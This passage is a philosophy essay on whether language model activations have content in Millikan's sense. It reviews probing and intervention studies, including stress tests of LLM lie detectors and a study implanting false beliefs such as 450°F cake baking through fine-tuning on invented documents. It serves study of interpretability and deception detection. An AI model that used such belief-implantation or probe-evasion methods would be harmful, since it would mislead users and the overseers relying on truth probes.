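Some rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular answer. For example, a computer can run a program that a model has written and reward the model only if the program passes a set of tests. If the program crashes, the model gets no reward, even if every programmer expected it to work. In these cases, training can direct activations toward something other than human beliefs.

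But the reward depends on what a program does, and people's beliefs may still have shaped the tests. If the tests for a sorting program contain only short lists, training will favour programs that sort short lists. A wrong proof is less likely to pass a proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof. The checker's result depends on whether one line of symbols follows from others, so its rewards could give activations content about proofs, or perhaps about numbers, but they wouldn't give them content about rain.

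Robots come closer to the kind of success that Millikan had in mind. In SayCan, an early system, a language model broke an instruction into steps for a robot, but the model received no further training based on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states were about. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they contrast such systems with newer ones, including Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. They argue that some of the newer systems' internal states persist because those states help the robot bring about a certain result in the world.

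The training method still matters. A robot that learns by imitating recordings of a person picking up cups can score well by moving as the person did. If its reward instead depends on whether the cup ends up on the shelf, its score depends on where the cup actually is. An activation that helps the robot reach for the cup could then be about the cup in much the same way as the frog's signal is about food. This is the best answer to the claim that training can only direct activations toward human beliefs, but it covers only things like cups and shelves, and it doesn't apply to a chatbot that has never controlled a robot.

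### Later layers as consumers

Millikan could not accept Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions as they stand, because she denies that carrying information can be a sign's function. She would ask what uses the activation, and what had to be true for that use to succeed. The obvious consumers of an activation in an earlier layer are the later layers, which use it to predict the next word.

In pre-training, the later layers' use of the activation helps prediction when it makes the actual next word more probable. Suppose that log entries about rain usually go on to mention wet roads. When the careless assistant falsely wrote that it was raining, it probably also wrote that the roads were wet. The later layers therefore predict the 30 false entries as well as the 970 true ones. They also predict well in the novels, where rain is followed by umbrellas. A model in pre-training gains as much from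 predicting a false report as from predicting a true one, whereas a frog that catches a speck of dirt gets no food.

So the condition that had to hold was something like "this text describes rain", rather than "it was raining". The false entries and the novels also meet this condition. It is still more than a fact about particular words, because people can describe rain in many ways, some without the word "rain".

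Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a similar conclusion about a simpler kind of system. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Mallory analyses one algorithm for creating these lists in terms of producers and consumers, and concludes that the embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, like bee dances, and that they describe the contexts in which words appear.

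A defender could argue that pre-training gives activations content about general facts of the world, such as that rain wets roads, even if it gives them none about the weather on a particular day. Millikan allows a state to represent something that its owner cannot detect, as when the kimu's enjoyment of red represents the absence of snorf. And the fact that rain wets roads helps explain why both the log and the novels mention wet roads after rain. The argument is weaker where people commonly write something false, since information about how well bats see doesn't help a model predict what people write about them.

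Fine-tuning changes what counts as success, so it could change what must be true for the later layers' use of an activation to succeed. If the reward depends on whether an answer is true, Millikan's theory may support Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion without their claim that the activation's function is to carry information. If the reward depends only on what judges believe, the difficulty about the bats arises again.

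### Meaning in the output

A model's sentences might have meaning even if its activations are only about text, just as a photocopier can print "It rained on Tuesday" although nothing inside it is about rain. Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to the words a model produces instead of to its internal states.

Grindrod argues that a language model picks up the factors that led people to repeat a word, which for Millikan include what the word's earlier uses did for speakers and hearers. A model that predicts each word from only the previous word picks up very little about why people use it. The blog post *LLMs and meaning (again)* disputes Grindrod's argument, pointing out that good answers don't show that a model's hidden states stand for the meanings people have in mind. This would be a strong objection to a claim about activations, but it is weaker against a claim about outputs, because a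 word could inherit its function from earlier uses even if the system that copied it represented nothing.

Other philosophers reach the same conclusion without relying on Millikan. Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes arguments by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, and by Steffen Koch, that models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training texts. Someone who has never met Napoleon can refer to him by using the name as others have used it, and perhaps a model can too. Rhee accepts this but adds that a history of use doesn't explain how a model selects the right thing from the many associated with a name, such as Paris in Texas when the conversation is about Texas.

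Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs have no meaning because models lack the beliefs and intentions that meaning requires. A person who tells a stranger how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University thinks of possible routes and intends to pass on what she believes. They argue that a language model has learned only to predict pieces of text, and that any beliefs it has are about which pieces go together.

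Their description of training doesn't quite fit models fine-tuned with rewards, where there is often no correct next word to predict and the reward depends on the whole answer. But this doesn't show that the models intend to tell anyone anything, so the disagreement with Grindrod is mainly about whether words need such an intention to have content. For Millikan, even a liar's words get their content from how people have used them before. If that history is enough, a model that produces "it is raining" without intending anything can also say something true or false about the weather. If Shea is right to doubt that words have functions apart from the purposes of the people who use them, Grindrod's argument loses its main support.

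## What experiments on activations show

Researchers can compare a model's activations with the world directly, even if the model has only processed text. Most such experiments use a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from another model's activations. To build a probe for location, researchers run thousands of place names through a language model and record the activation that one layer computes for each. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Researchers train the probe on some of the recorded activations, which sets the weights so that the sums come close to the places' true coordinates, without changing the language model. They then test the probe on places it was not trained on.

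Probes are usually scored by R², the share of the variation in the true values that their predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

A good score on new places is evidence that the activations carry natural information about location, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call such decoding "merely correlational" and say that researchers have to change the activations and watch the output to learn what the model relies on. Even that doesn't show whether an activation has content, which on Millikan's theory depends on what had to be true for its consumers to succeed in the past.

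### Colours, places and dates

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, studied colour words in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the words' activations with a colour chart on which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. Words for similar colours tended to have similar activations. When the words appeared in simple sentences, BERT's best layer showed a modest rank correlation of 0.24, but the correlation was no longer significant when they shuffled the colours. A linear probe on BERT explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour with the correct colours than with colours reassigned at random.

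But fastText, a set of word embeddings based on which words appear near one another, did almost as well. Its rank correlation was 0.23, and its probe beat the random control by 72 points.

The best-known study of this kind is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They used Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, and collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, among other things. On the largest model, with 70 billion weights, linear probes predicted the places' coordinates with an R² of 0.91 and the historical figures' years of death with an R² of 0.84. More complicated probes were hardly any better. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the R² was only 0.36.

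### When the text matches the world

Williams warns that a match like this could arise in two ways even if the model doesn't represent the world. It could be a coincidence, since almost any structure can be paired with some other. Or the activations could match patterns in text that in turn match the world, while the model relies only on the text patterns. Coincidence is unlikely here, because the probes work on new names and fail when researchers shuffle the answers, but the second explanation is much harder to rule out.

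Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested it by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with fixed word vectors like fastText's. In one version he averaged the vectors of the words in a name. In another he used a single vector for each Wikipedia article, so that places sharing a name had different vectors. Neither version runs the name through a language model.

| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
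|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Activations of Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The activations are clearly better than the article vectors for places, but not for dates. The comparison slightly favors the article vectors, because they are already matched to the right place or person, while the model has to identify them from the name. Barenholtz concludes that a good probe score can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words.

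He also looked at which words had vectors closest to those of places in different parts of the world. Places farther east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places farther west were closer to the names of American universities, though none of these words specifies a coordinate.

For Millikan, this wouldn't stop the activations from being natural signs. If people write about eastern places in British spelling for a reason that persists, the spelling is one more link in the chain from a place to an activation. If a probe put a Caribbean island in the Indian Ocean because texts about it use British spelling, the probe would have misread the sign, as the hunter does with the five odd tracks. So Williams's explanation from text competes with the claim that the model represents places, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that the model's activations carry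 natural information about them. The weaker claim is well supported, but it's also true of simple word vectors, so it doesn't help much in explaining what is special about language models.

The scores are also weaker evidence than they seem that the information amounts to a map. Barenholtz calculates that someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed that country's average location, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the probe's predictions for Llama 2 correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

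Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated this problem. A model might store only a place's country, and the probe might learn where each country is from its own training data. So they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. On average, the 70-billion-weight model's probe put 16% of other places closer to the right spot than the place itself. The figure was 7% when no country was left out, and chance would give 50%. The probes tended to put the left-out countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses a newer method to look for curved patterns in Llama 2's activations, with some of the same data on American places and on songs, films and books. However, a better description of the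 pattern doesn't settle whether it comes from word associations.

### Truth and likely wording

Another way to test the explanation from text is to find cases where the more probable text is false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) did this for probes that classify statements as true or false. True statements are often more predictable, so a probe might be detecting likely wording. But after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 gave the highest probability among countries to France, which makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 across the paper's negated statements about cities and −0.89 across its negated translations from Spanish.

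They also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability diverged. But probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers classified the ordinary Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the larger models. This is good evidence that the models' activations distinguish truth from likely wording, at least for simple statements.

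Marks and Tegmark admit that they can't separate truth from common belief, because all their statements were uncontroversial. As with the bats, a probe that detected what most people believe would get all of them right. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) has some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. The direction in the activations that separated what people of a past era believed from what they did not was almost unrelated to the truth direction. But people have since given up those beliefs, which are mostly described as false in text written today. Facts that most current text gets wrong would be a better test.

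Newer tests are harder for the probes to pass. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on eight earlier probes, and each probe failed at least one. In the first test, they showed the model a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, to make false answers more likely than true ones. In the second, they told the model to put its answer in square brackets and compared a wrong answer in brackets with a right one in parentheses. The third involved a character who privately believed something false. A new linear probe, trained on data that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three tests.

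Earlier probes may have failed because of how researchers trained them, not because the activations lacked the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point more generally. If a model always gives the answer its instructions prescribe, a probe trained on its activations can't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, and more data of the same kind won't help. Only cases where the two differ will show which one the probe has learned. There may also be no single truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the direction varies with the layer, the kind of task and the instructions in the prompt.

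### Changing the activations

In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running to see how its output changes. Marks and Tegmark had Llama 2 label statements about Spanish translations true or false, and shifted its activations along the line from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, the shift scored 0.85, and the opposite shift, applied to true statements, scored 0.97.

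The direction a more standard probe learned from the same statements scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the translations about as well. So a probe can be accurate without finding what the model mainly uses. The direction from likely to unlikely wording scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor guide to truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true translations also tend to be likely, but they couldn't fully explain the result.

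Gurnee and Tegmark found one unit in the smallest Llama 2 model whose value rose with the release date of a song, film or book. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a work. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When researchers amplified the pattern, the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything, including a question about high-calorie food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz borrow Millikan's term "same-tracking" from *Beyond Concepts* for the way such a pattern connects different descriptions of one thing.

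These results show that the models use the activations, but Williams requires more before the activations count as representing the world. The model must exploit the match between its activations and the world. For Williams, this means that its processing must be sensitive to the relations among activations that make up the match, and that it must succeed at its task because those relations match the world. Neurons in a brain may differ slightly in colour, and someone could pair their colours with things outside the brain, but no process in the brain is sensitive to them.

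Language models can probably meet the sensitivity condition in some cases. Mallory points out in *Formats of representation in large language models* that the attention mechanism, which passes information between words, works by comparing activations with one another, so relations among activations can affect what the model does. Williams also cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who extracted the change that led a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to activations for other countries. Adding it for China, for example, produced "Beijing", though the change had no effect in 37% of cases.

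It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), which Williams describes, shifting activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models much worse at naming its country, while shifting them toward the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams cautions that both models had only been pre-trained, so their success should be measured by how probable their answers were as text, whether or not they were true. Williams adds that the experimenters didn't compare the effect with that of changing how well the activations matched patterns in text.

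Williams proposes an experiment that would make this comparison. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the cities people mention most with each country, and see which adjustment improves performance more. They would measure performance by text prediction in a pre-trained model and by correct answers in a model fine-tuned to give them. This is the right kind of test because it concerns what the activation has to match for its consumers to succeed. But even if fitting the real capitals helped more, the result could reflect how people write about capitals, unless the experimenters had also ruled out subtler patterns in text.

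### Othello, taxis and planets

The strongest case for an internal model of a world comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could recover from its activations which squares were empty, black or white. When the researchers edited the activations so that a probe classified a piece as the other colour, the model's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the edited board, even for boards that could never arise in a real game. Linear probes worked poorly at first, but Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that they worked well when trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

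The edit is like holding a bar magnet over Millikan's bacteria. The later layers still use the activation, but it no longer matches the board that the moves produced. In training, their predictions succeeded because the activation matched the board, so her theory gives a good reason to call the edited activation false.

But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves determines the position exactly and the records contain no errors or fiction. A model that predicts legal moves well therefore has to keep track of the position somehow. With the weather log, by contrast, a model can predict wet roads from a false report of rain. The Othello position is also little more than a summary of the moves so far, so success with Othello doesn't show that a model can get from text to something beyond it.

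A neural network can predict well without an accurate picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions from New York taxi rides. The models almost always chose legal turns, but the street map implied by their choices contained streets that don't exist, and they often failed when forced to detour. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but after further training to predict forces, its results didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

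These failures weaken the argument that a model will track the situation behind a text because doing so is the most efficient way to predict the text. New York's streets and the planets' orbits both follow strict rules, yet the models learned another way to predict well enough. Their activations may still be about something, since a taxi driver with a wrong idea of the streets still has an idea of the streets.

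### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can also create cases where text and world disagree by changing the text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained copies of Llama 3.3 on tens of thousands of invented documents, each set built around a false claim. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Afterwards, standard truth probes mostly classified the false claims as true and the corresponding facts as false, except for the most absurd claims. The models also used the claims in related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them.

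The probes gave much the same result when the researchers left the weights unchanged and stated a false claim persuasively in the prompt. But those models often gave up the claim when challenged, so probes and behaviour disagreed, whereas they had agreed for models trained on false documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training can narrow this gap. After practice with 10,000 other false facts, a model accepted new ones from a specially marked part of the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9%, and its activations resembled those of models trained on false documents.

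Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed many of the plausible ones about recent events. The researchers caution that even a successful probe doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the probe may be detecting odd features of the invented documents, such as how often they describe things as surprising.

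Suppose a probe classifies the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F as true. The activation isn't a natural sign of this, because the claim is false. Whether the activation is also false depends on which training gave it its function, and the probe's score would be the same whichever training that was. If it was the training on invented documents, the activation may correctly represent what the documents say. If it was the model's earlier fine-tuning, which may have rewarded correct answers, the activation is supposed to track how people really bake cakes, and it is false.
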